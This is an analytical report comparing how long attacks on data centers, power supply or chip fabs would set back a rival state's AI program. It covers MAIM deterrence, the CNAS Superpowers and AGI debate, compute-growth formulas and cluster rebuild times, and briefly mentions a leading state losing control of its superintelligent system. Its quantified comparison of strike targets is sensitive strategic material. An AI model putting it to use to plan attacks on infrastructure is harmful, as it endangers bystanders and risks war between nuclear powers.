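# Data Centers, Power Supply or Chip Fabs: How Long Would Attacks on Each Set Back a Rival's AI Program?

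## Why would a state want to delay a rival's AI program, and what could it hit?

Making and running a frontier AI model, one of the most capable at a given time, requires data centers full of specialized chips, power plants to supply them, and factories to produce the chips. Since 2025 a number of strategists, most of them American, have discussed whether a state could slow a rival's AI program by attacking these facilities, and at what risk. They nearly always have the United States and China in mind.

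Data centers have already been attacked, though in a conventional war rather than an AI race. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in response to Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that where to build such sites, once only a commercial decision, is becoming a strategic one.

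How much an attack would achieve depends heavily on which part of the industry it hit. A strike on chips already in use would do different damage, on a different timetable, from a strike on the factory that makes next year's chips.

### What an AI program runs on

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. They do this on a training cluster, a large group of AI chips in one or more buildings, linked to train a single model. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and by 2030 a single frontier model might need millions.

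Compute is the processing power of these chips. Developers use it for big training runs, but also to test research ideas and run finished models for customers, so a program that loses one cluster can usually move some work to its remaining chips.

A cluster needs a great deal of electricity, and because the chips turn almost all of it into heat, it needs cooling equipment to match. Without power or cooling, the chips stop working but may well survive. Countries differ considerably in how much power they can spare. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, single out electricity as China's advantage and suggest that its vast power construction program could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

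An attack can reduce a rival's compute stock or its compute flow. The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time. The compute flow is the new chips that manufacturers make and developers install each month or year. Bombing a data center destroys stock, while bombing a chip factory cuts flow but leaves the chips already in service running.

Chip factories, or fabs, build circuits on silicon wafers, and Taiwan is central to the production of the most advanced AI chips. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using EUV lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. To become an AI accelerator, a processor must then go through advanced packaging, which joins it to its memory chips. These are a specialized product called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.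 Analysts call a step like these a chokepoint if few suppliers can perform it and a lost supplier would take a long time to replace.

Governments already fight over this supply chain by peaceful means. In *Sharper* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie argue that Washington should look upstream to chipmaking equipment, because controls on chips restrict what China can acquire today, while controls on manufacturing limit what it can produce for years to come. Beijing is trying to rely less on foreign suppliers. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reports that Beijing has told data center operators to buy more than half of their semiconductors from Chinese producers and Chinese fabs to source half of their tools at home. Egan and Nie are writing about trade rules,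 but bombing involves the same trade-off. The further up the chain a state intervenes, the longer the effect may last and the later it may begin.

Mark Beall, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, lists the needs of an advanced AI program as "compute, electricity, and expertise". Researchers and their expertise would survive the loss of any machine, as would any backup copy of a model. An attack on hardware would therefore delay a program but not send it back to the beginning.

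### Preventing a rival's dominance

The best-known case for threatening such attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up every kind of military innovation at once. It might learn to locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and so escape the threat of retaliation that has restrained nuclear powers since the Cold War. They call this a strategic monopoly on power. If the leading state lost control of its own system, everyone else would be in just as much danger.

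On either path, rivals have a reason to act before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for such thinking. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, and the paper argues that MAIM largely exists already because AI projects are easy to sabotage. Its ladder of responses starts with espionage, which a worried state would use to learn how far the rival has come. The state might then covertly sabotage the rival's training, and after that launch cyberattacks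 that the victim can plainly see. The next step is physical, or "kinetic", attacks on data centers, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and the last is wider conflict. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that states make the ladder clear to each other in advance, build AI infrastructure far from population centers, and open data centers to some outside scrutiny.

The most cited proposal for holding AI infrastructure at risk assumes that some form of sabotage would delay a project long enough to matter, though it does not depend on bombing. But a state might find a data center easy to damage and still gain only a few weeks.

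In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics who doubt that the threat would be credible or stable. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and each generation designs the next. David Abecassis, one of the critics, suggests that this could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

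Which attacks could work depends on how long a recursion takes. If it takes weeks, only an attack that stops the rival's existing chips at once can interrupt it, and the loss of a fab would be irrelevant. If it takes two years, an attack on the supply of new chips could take effect before the end. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware "for months or years". Overall, they hope to gain some years, until states can move to a verifiable deterrence regime.

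They are also confident that the targets will stay exposed, because frontier data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Beall, by contrast, stresses that a nuclear program needs enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces, whereas the resources for advanced AI sit in dozens of facilities around the world, with more every year. The two views are partly compatible, because many sites can do useful AI work while few can train a frontier model. But a program that spreads its compute over more large sites loses less when one is hit. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the MAIM argument as covering strikes on energy infrastructure as well as compute, which gives an attacker more targets but also puts more bystanders at risk.

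### Retaliating for a stolen model

A state might also strike because a rival had stolen one of its frontier models. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) recalled two earlier hacking campaigns, the Chinese Titan Rain intrusions against the American government and defense contractors more than twenty years ago and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". A thief would need to copy only the model's weights, which are a set of files.

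Destroying the thief's hardware would not recover the copied weights, but it could reduce how many copies of the model the thief can run and slow any attempt to train a better one from it. It could also serve purely as punishment, to discourage further theft. In that case, the length of the delay would matter much less than the harm done, and the attacker could inflict harm in many other ways.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for this kind of retaliation that is as worked out as MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say explicitly that MAIM means preemption. A state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked it first. A state could have both motives in the same crisis, since a stolen model might bring a rival within reach of dominance.

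### The idea reaches the policy debate

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes, the deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program and a former national security official in the Obama administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is generally defined as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Among other things, *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

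Stokes is more skeptical than Hendrycks and colleagues about what AGI would bring. He argues that the state that built it would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might sometimes fail. He doubts that AGI is the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley. He also warns that its arrival might be neither distinct nor observable. These points weaken the case for a preventive strike, because a rival might gain less from AGI than feared, and it may be impossible to recognize when to act.

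*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (华侨网, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's September 4 coverage of the report, says that Stokes sets out diplomatic, espionage, cyber and kinetic measures. The kinetic measures it describes include military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has completed one. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, in a passage quoted by the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He is less concerned about cyberattacks, which he says "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

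At an online event on Thursday, September 3, a week after the report, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This goes further than the recommended exercise, which would explore whether and when a government might act, because working out the necessary evidence is early preparation for acting. Stokes did not call for an attack.

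Many retellings lost these distinctions. Wilkins called the scenario exercise "readiness drills". The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that instruction to Stokes. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presented an option as a proposal. These imprecise versions matter because Chinese readers see them too. 华侨网 conceded that a think tank's report is not an American government decision, but said that airing such an idea in public still poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who said it would be extremely reckless to strike China's data centers based on how it might someday use them.

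By 2025, RAND, a research organization with close ties to the American military, was already running crisis games about AGI in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). If someone in such a game proposed a strike, the players would need an estimate of its benefits and drawbacks.

### How to compare the targets

The basic measure of an attack is delay, meaning how much later a program reaches a given level of capability than it otherwise would have. The value of a delay depends on the size of the lead. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, put Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba only a few months behind their American competitors. In a race that close, a three-month delay could decide who arrives first, though it is very little compared with the several years that Hendrycks and Khoja hope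 to gain.

A strategist needs to estimate delay, meaning how far an attack would set back the rival's AI program. Delay is easy to confuse with reconstitution time, the time needed to restore a destroyed facility's function by repair, rebuilding or substitution. If a developer needs a year to replace a wrecked cluster but keeps its most important research going on other chips, its program may fall only three or four months behind. News reports tend to give the reconstitution time, because engineers can estimate it from construction schedules and equipment orders.

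How soon the delay begins also matters. Losing a working cluster slows the developer the same day. After a fab is lost, developers keep installing chips that have already left the factory, and run short only when later deliveries fail to arrive. A slow effect is of little use against a project that is months from completion, and it gives the victim time to find other suppliers or retaliate.

An attack also risks escalation. The outcomes range from a cyberattack that the victim chooses not to retaliate against to a war between two nuclear-armed states. The risk depends on what the attacker hits and where, whether people die, and what the victim believes the attacker will do next.

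Finally, an attack can harm bystanders and the attacker itself. Ordinary businesses rent space in the same data centers as AI developers, and households use the same power grid. The problem is worst with fabs, because American and Chinese developers have both relied on chips from Taiwan, so a state that destroyed the fabs there could cut off its own supply.

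## How does physical damage turn into months of delay?

If an attacker destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips in one night but chip factories kept delivering new ones on schedule, the country would regain its old compute stock in about eight months at the industry's current growth rate. After two or three years, the loss would barely affect its total compute. If the attacker instead left every working chip intact but held new deliveries to 10% of the plan, the country would lose nothing on the first day but would be more than two years behind schedule a few years later.

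Both results come from a short calculation that covers only chips. Estimating the effect on AI capability is harder, because nobody knows how fast AI research would go with far fewer chips.

### Losing chips and losing deliveries

The compute stock has been growing roughly exponentially, so we can write it as S0·e^(gt), where S0 is the stock on the day of the attack, t is the time since then and g is the growth rate. If the stock doubles every D months, g is ln 2 divided by D.

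The attacker destroys a fraction f of the stock at time zero. If deliveries continue on schedule, the country is short by the same amount, f·S0, at every later date. Its stock is therefore

S0·e^(gt) − f·S0

and it gets back to S0 when e^(gt) equals 1 + f, which takes ln(1 + f)/g. For a higher level L, the country would have needed ln(L/S0)/g without the attack, and needs ln(L/S0 + f)/g with it. The difference is the delay:

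ln(1 + f·S0/L)/g

As L rises, the delay shrinks towards zero, because the missing chips make up less and less of the total.

Suppose the stock doubles every seven months and f is 0.9. The country regains its old stock after about 6.5 months. Without the attack, it would have reached ten times its old stock after 23 months, and the attack delays that by less than a month. The first seven months of deliveries add as much compute as the country had on the day of the attack, so the old chips soon matter little. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out.

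Now leave the stock intact and cut deliveries to a tenth. Planned deliveries up to time t add up to S0·(e^(gt) − 1), so the stock becomes

S0 + 0.1·S0·(e^(gt) − 1)

Reaching ten times S0 now requires e^(gt) to be 91 instead of 10, which takes an extra ln(9.1)/g, or about 22 months. Even the first doubling, due after seven months, comes 17 months late.

The table repeats the calculation for slower growth.

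| | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned time to reach ten times the old stock | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| Time to regain the old stock after losing 90% of it | 6.5 months | 8.3 months | 11.1 months |
| Delay at ten times the old stock after losing 90% | 0.9 months | 1.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Delay at ten times the old stock with deliveries at 10% | 22 months | 29 months | 38 months |

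All these delays are proportional to the doubling time, so the same damage costs a slow-growing program more months than a fast-growing one.

The last row of the table assumes that the cut never ends. With a seven-month doubling time, the country in the example reaches the tenfold level after almost four years, with deliveries at a tenth of the planned level throughout. If deliveries returned to the planned schedule after one year, the country would reach the tenfold level only about two months late. After a two-year cut it would be about six months late, and after a three-year cut about 14 months. The delay therefore depends heavily on how long the cut lasts, which for an attack on fabs depends on how fast the fabs could recover or others could replace them.

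A country whose stock of chips doubles every seven months receives as many chips in that time as it already has. Losing nine-tenths of deliveries for seven months therefore leaves it, in the long run, as short of compute as losing nine-tenths of its chips today. An attack on supply causes more lasting delay than an attack on data centers only if it holds deliveries down for more than about one doubling time.

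### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take about three months to go from sale to service, perhaps 16 million were running by then.

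The seven-month doubling time comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT. Growth has since slowed. In an entry of October 29, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that newly sold computing power had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This figure covers sales of new chips rather than total capacity, but if sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, total capacity ends up growing at the same rate. A November entry put the growth in compute capacity over one year at 2.6-fold.

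So the nine-month column is the best guide to an attack in late 2026, and the twelve-month column shows the effect of a further slowdown, which is plausible. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is still slowing, though these are not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year, which according to Epoch AI's May article means compute grows two- to threefold a year. At the low end, the stock doubles every twelve months.

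The November entry also reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents, as opposed to its raw computing speed, grew 4.6-fold in a year. H100-equivalents understate how well new chips run agents, so a program that lost future deliveries would lose more than the formulas show, at least for research that AI agents carry out.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas don't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI doesn't count retirements in its sales data either, and considers their effect on the total small while deliveries are growing so fast. But if deliveries fell to a tenth of their previous level for years, a program would have to rely on its old chips far longer than planned, and each failure would set it back more.

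The formulas also hold only if there is somewhere to install the new chips. Developers will have reserved space and power for the chips already on order, usually at new sites that an attack on existing data centers might not damage. Replacement chips ordered in addition to these would need buildings, cooling and electricity that the attack has destroyed. Installation takes time even in peacetime. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, though by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

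Investment is probably the biggest omission. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI's May article, and used up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the buildout. Destroyed data centers earn nothing, and investors and insurers might hesitate to put another hundred billion dollars into buildings an enemy has shown it will bomb. In that case, destroying existing chips would also reduce deliveries of new ones. Suppose the country lost 90% of its chips and received only half its planned deliveries from then on. With a nine-month doubling time, it would regain its old stock after 13 months instead of eight, and reach ten times that stock nine or ten months late instead of one.

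However, a government might guarantee the investments or outbid foreign buyers for chips, and the country would then recover faster than the formulas predict. An attacker can't know in advance whether it will frighten off the rival's investors or provoke a national emergency program.

### From chips to capability

A program can regain its old capability without replacing all its lost chips, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with each chip. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gains from better algorithms. A developer that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

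Epoch AI compared the capability of leading models with their training compute and estimated that software improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has also been growing four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiply the effective compute of frontier training by roughly 24 to 30 each year, and better software accounts for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

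The first case assumes that software improves sixfold a year whatever happens to the chips, that the whole chip stock is available for AI development, and that the stock would again double every nine months without an attack. After losing 90% of its chips, the country recovers its old effective compute in about 4.5 months, compared with 8.3 without software progress. Software progress reduces the delay from a supply cut even more. If deliveries fall to a tenth of the planned level, the chip stock reaches the level planned for month 30 29 months late, but effective compute reaches its planned level for that month only eight or nine months late.

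That assumption is too generous, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. At the other extreme, suppose that software stops improving until the country has its old stock back. The country then needs the full 8.3 months to recover its old effective compute, and it loses 8.3 months of research that later chip deliveries don't restore. Even years afterwards, when the missing chips would be a negligible share of its stock, the program is still about 5.5 months behind. For a strike on data centers, most of the lasting delay may come from lost research time.

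In a supply cut, research would slow gradually. If software advanced only in step with the chip stock, the 29-month delay would remain 29 months. The gap between that and eight or nine months is very wide for a planner deciding whether an attack is worth the risk. Where the delay would fall depends on how much research slows when chips are scarce, which published simulations of strikes on AI compute have to assume.

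The gap between American and Chinese developers gives a rough check on how lost compute translates into delay. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage at around tenfold in compute and about seven months in capability. If effective compute grows 24- to 30-fold a year, a tenfold difference equals a little over eight months of growth, which is roughly consistent with the reported lead. But Chinese developers can study the leaders' models and read their papers. If an attack hit the leading program, it would have fewer chips and nobody ahead to learn from, so it might be delayed longer than this comparison implies.

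### How much does research depend on compute?

Developers use a lot of compute for research. From media reports, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Denain and Wu, also of Epoch AI, describe the training run that produces a named model as only the last step in a long process. Before that run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases.

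A lab with plenty of chips runs some experiments of doubtful value because it can, and would drop those first if it lost compute, so heavy use of compute doesn't prove that research would stop without it. Epoch AI noted in a May article that companies could keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. The attacks would leave a program with much less than that, and its progress would depend partly on how well it chose its remaining experiments.

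*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models design experiments and interpret the results, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, did the programming, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Under the same conditions, 24 human experts worked on the problems, at least two on each, and the best human attempt became the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). By the paper's definition, doubling a researcher's skill at experiments is equivalent to doubling the compute available for them. Among leading models, compute efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

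Taken at face value, this suggests that better models could bring a program with a tenth of its chips back to its earlier pace of research within about ten months. The program would still be behind where it would have been without the loss, because the same models would have sped up research on the full stock too. Training those models also takes chips.

The experiments were also small enough to fit on one chip each, and the models ran them one after another. An attack that spared a tenth of a large stock would leave enough chips for thousands of such experiments, but it would sharply limit the number and size of the experiments researchers could run at once. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that longer runs and bigger clusters are not interchangeable, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round. A lab also needs some large experiments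 to check whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a big one, and *TasteVal* does not test how well AI models can do without them.

Other results in *TasteVal* point to slower progress. Based only on the quality of the final solutions, ignoring compute, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submitted solutions by originality, and it found none with a newly invented component. Most of the better ones combined published methods. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems.

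*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test by Epoch AI in which AI agents had to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. These agents were short of ideas, and more compute might not have helped much. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* draws a similar conclusion from its own tests. It predicts that AI agents will speed up narrow tasks with checkable results, such as making models more efficient, but doubts that this will lead to explosive progress.

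If they are right, human researchers will keep supplying most of the new ideas and will need chips to test them, so an attack that removed most of the chips would slow research noticeably. If the trend in *TasteVal* carries over to frontier research, compute will matter less and less. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that improvements in research judgment alone could set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call these numbers naive extrapolations, but the possibility should worry anyone who plans to slow a rival by cutting only its supply of new chips.

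An attacker might notice if a rival's AI progress sped up. Epoch AI tracks capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In tests on synthetic data, the index could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. This only works for models that outsiders can test, and a government-run project in a crisis might not release any.

### Delay to a training run, a company or a nation

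The same damage produces very different delays depending on what the attacker wants to slow.

A single training run is the easiest part of an AI program to interrupt. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so if a copy survives elsewhere, they lose only the work done since it was saved. They then need another cluster to finish the run. If the company has a cluster of similar size serving customers, it can reassign that one and may lose a few weeks. If the only alternative is half as large, the rest of the run takes about twice as long. Large clusters also become more common over time. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a cluster that has no equal today may have several equals within a year or two.

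A company has more ways to recover, mostly because it can rent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute from cloud providers, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. The leading companies' compute has also been growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled each year up to 2025, doubling every six months. At that rate, it could regain its old stock 5.6 months after losing 90%. But growing that fast requires taking a larger share of the world's chips, which gets harder as the share rises.

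Even a long delay at one company may barely set back its country's AI program. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with a score of 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. If an attack had kept OpenAI from finishing its model, the best American system would have been only slightly weaker.

A nation can also move chips between users. Epoch AI's May article estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, cloud customers and jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. A government could in principle replace everything its leading lab had lost by taking over some of these chips, provided it could link them well enough for training.

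A given loss also matters more to a country with less total compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. If those shares also held at the end of 2025, the United States had about 11.5 million H100-equivalents in service. Losing as much compute as OpenAI uses, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, would have removed roughly 15% of the US stock, which deliveries would replace in under two months if the stock doubled every nine months. An equal loss in China would have removed about all of the country's AI compute.

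## How long would it take to replace a destroyed training cluster?

Rebuilding a large training cluster from bare ground would probably take one to two years, and could take four if the developer had to wait for a new connection to the power grid. If the developer could rent a cluster already running, it might resume training within a month or two, though perhaps at a slower pace.

### Chips, building, power and installation

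A working cluster needs chips, a building with cooling, a power supply and a network connecting the chips. Technicians then have to install and test everything, which the industry calls commissioning. The developer can order chips while the building is still under construction, so replacing the cluster takes as long as the slowest part, plus the time for commissioning.

One cluster needs only a small share of the world's chip production, even though chips are scarce. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5% of the total for the five large chip suppliers it covers, so the total was about 4.5 million. The largest AI data center then held about 470,000, or less than ten days of those shipments. If shipments have since grown 2.5-fold a year, they reached about nine million a quarter by autumn 2026, and the 1.1 million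 H100-equivalents at today's largest site equal eleven days of shipments. That growth rate looks about right for at least Google's chips, whose shipments rose from just under a million H100-equivalents to the two million that Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026.

But chipmakers have already promised nearly all of these chips to customers. A developer that lost its cluster would have to outbid other buyers, persuade them to wait, or get a government to move it up the queue.

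Buildings usually take much longer. According to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), the shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. AI companies tend to be faster, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. These sites open in stages, though, and take longer to reach full size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, but the one-year figure was a company's own projection.

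Construction has been speeding up. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images of 138 American projects and found that they finished about five months sooner than assumed in older planning models, and that big campuses took no longer than small ones. SynMax sells construction forecasts, and its finding covers only projects that broke ground. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, which also uses SynMax's estimates, reports possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites, though the companies deny them. Both findings could be correct, because a site can go up faster than earlier ones and still miss the date its owner announced.

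The fastest well-known build, xAI's first large cluster, took 122 days and was completed in 2024, according to the investment firm BOND. xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so the walls and roof were already there. Meta saved time in 2025 by installing chips in climate-controlled tents before its permanent buildings were ready. SynMax leaves the tents out of its medians, partly because they carry more operational risk. Another option is modules the size of a shipping container, each with about a megawatt of chips, power equipment and cooling already inside. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* says one supplier can deploy them in as little as three months, but predicts that gigawatt clusters will still need proper buildings. Matching a cluster of that size would take about a thousand modules.

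Power can take the longest to secure. Lovely, citing the property company JLL, reports that American developers wait an average of four years between asking a utility for a connection and receiving electricity, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Developers still manage to open sites within two years by applying long before they build, or by running their own power plant until the grid connection arrives. A developer that rebuilt on the original site might keep its existing connection, so the four-year wait matters most to one that has to start again somewhere else.

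Epoch AI assumes that the last stage, from a finished roof to first operation, takes 150 days. This includes work on the interior, the racks of chips and the network. CoreWeave has shown that installation may take only weeks in a building that is already complete.

| Part | Fast case | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for the largest site | Eleven days of world shipments, with priority over other buyers | A wait behind existing orders |
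| Building | 122 days including installation, inside an existing factory | 18–24 months for the shell |
| Grid power | No wait, if the old connection survives | Four years for a new American connection |
| Interior, network and testing | Weeks, in a finished building | About five months after the roof is complete |

These times assume total loss. A site that is only damaged, as Amazon's sites were in the Iranian drone attack, may keep its walls, its grid connection or many of its chips.

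### What a replacement costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power its computing equipment can draw. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. In November 2025 Epoch AI's figure for the total was $44 billion. Recent loans suggest that the $12 billion for construction is about right. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips.

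The largest sites now have roughly a gigawatt of IT power. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) projects that the 14 largest publicly listed data center operators will invest close to $750 billion in 2026, and replacing one such site would take about 5% of that. This would be a heavy expense for the owner, but the industry as a whole could afford it, so time would limit replacement more than money.

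A developer could recover faster by paying to take over a nearly finished building intended for another company, which would then have to wait. Arnold counts more than 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide. SynMax found announcements of over 30 gigawatts due to open in 2026 and considers about 10 gigawatts likely to open that year, which is still about a gigawatt every five weeks. A developer that secured the next suitable buildings would skip most of the construction and the wait for power, and could resume training in a few months, depending on how fast it got chips.

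### How concentrated compute is

In September 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to infer the world total from chip sales. The database also leaves out many smaller sites, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly where the rest of the chips are.

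On these figures, the average site among the 86 holds about half a percent of the world's compute, and the largest holds about 3%. The 3% figure assumes that the working stock grew at a rate of 2.6 times a year, from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to around 37 million by November 2026.

The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has barely changed from 3% in a year, even though the largest site has more than doubled in size. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI projects 3.7 million for the start of 2028. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, a site of that size would still hold 3% to 4% of it. The record for power use at a single site is doubling every ten months, more slowly than the record for compute, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

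Each lab's compute is far more concentrated than the world's. At the end of 2025, one of the leading labs had about 40% of its compute on a single campus. Labs build this way because chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. Destroying the largest site might remove 3% of the world's compute, 40% of one lab's, and the only cluster on which that lab could finish its biggest training run on time. The lab's recovery would depend on how much of the world's remaining compute it could get.

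### Moving the work to surviving chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. The last column compares its central estimates with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in service.

| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
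|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total.

The fastest way for a lab to replace lost research compute is to use chips that were serving its users. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so if it lost a research cluster, it could move some experiments onto the chips it uses for serving. Its users would get slower service or tighter limits, and its revenue would fall. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model on the cloud company's own hardware, the lab may be unable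 to switch those chips to research.

The lab also has to deal with the companies that own the compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so to replace a cluster they would need a new contract with one of a few companies. Google DeepMind is better placed because its parent owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and probably gives DeepMind less than half of that. Google's management could therefore make up a large loss without asking another company, although it might have to let down its cloud customers.

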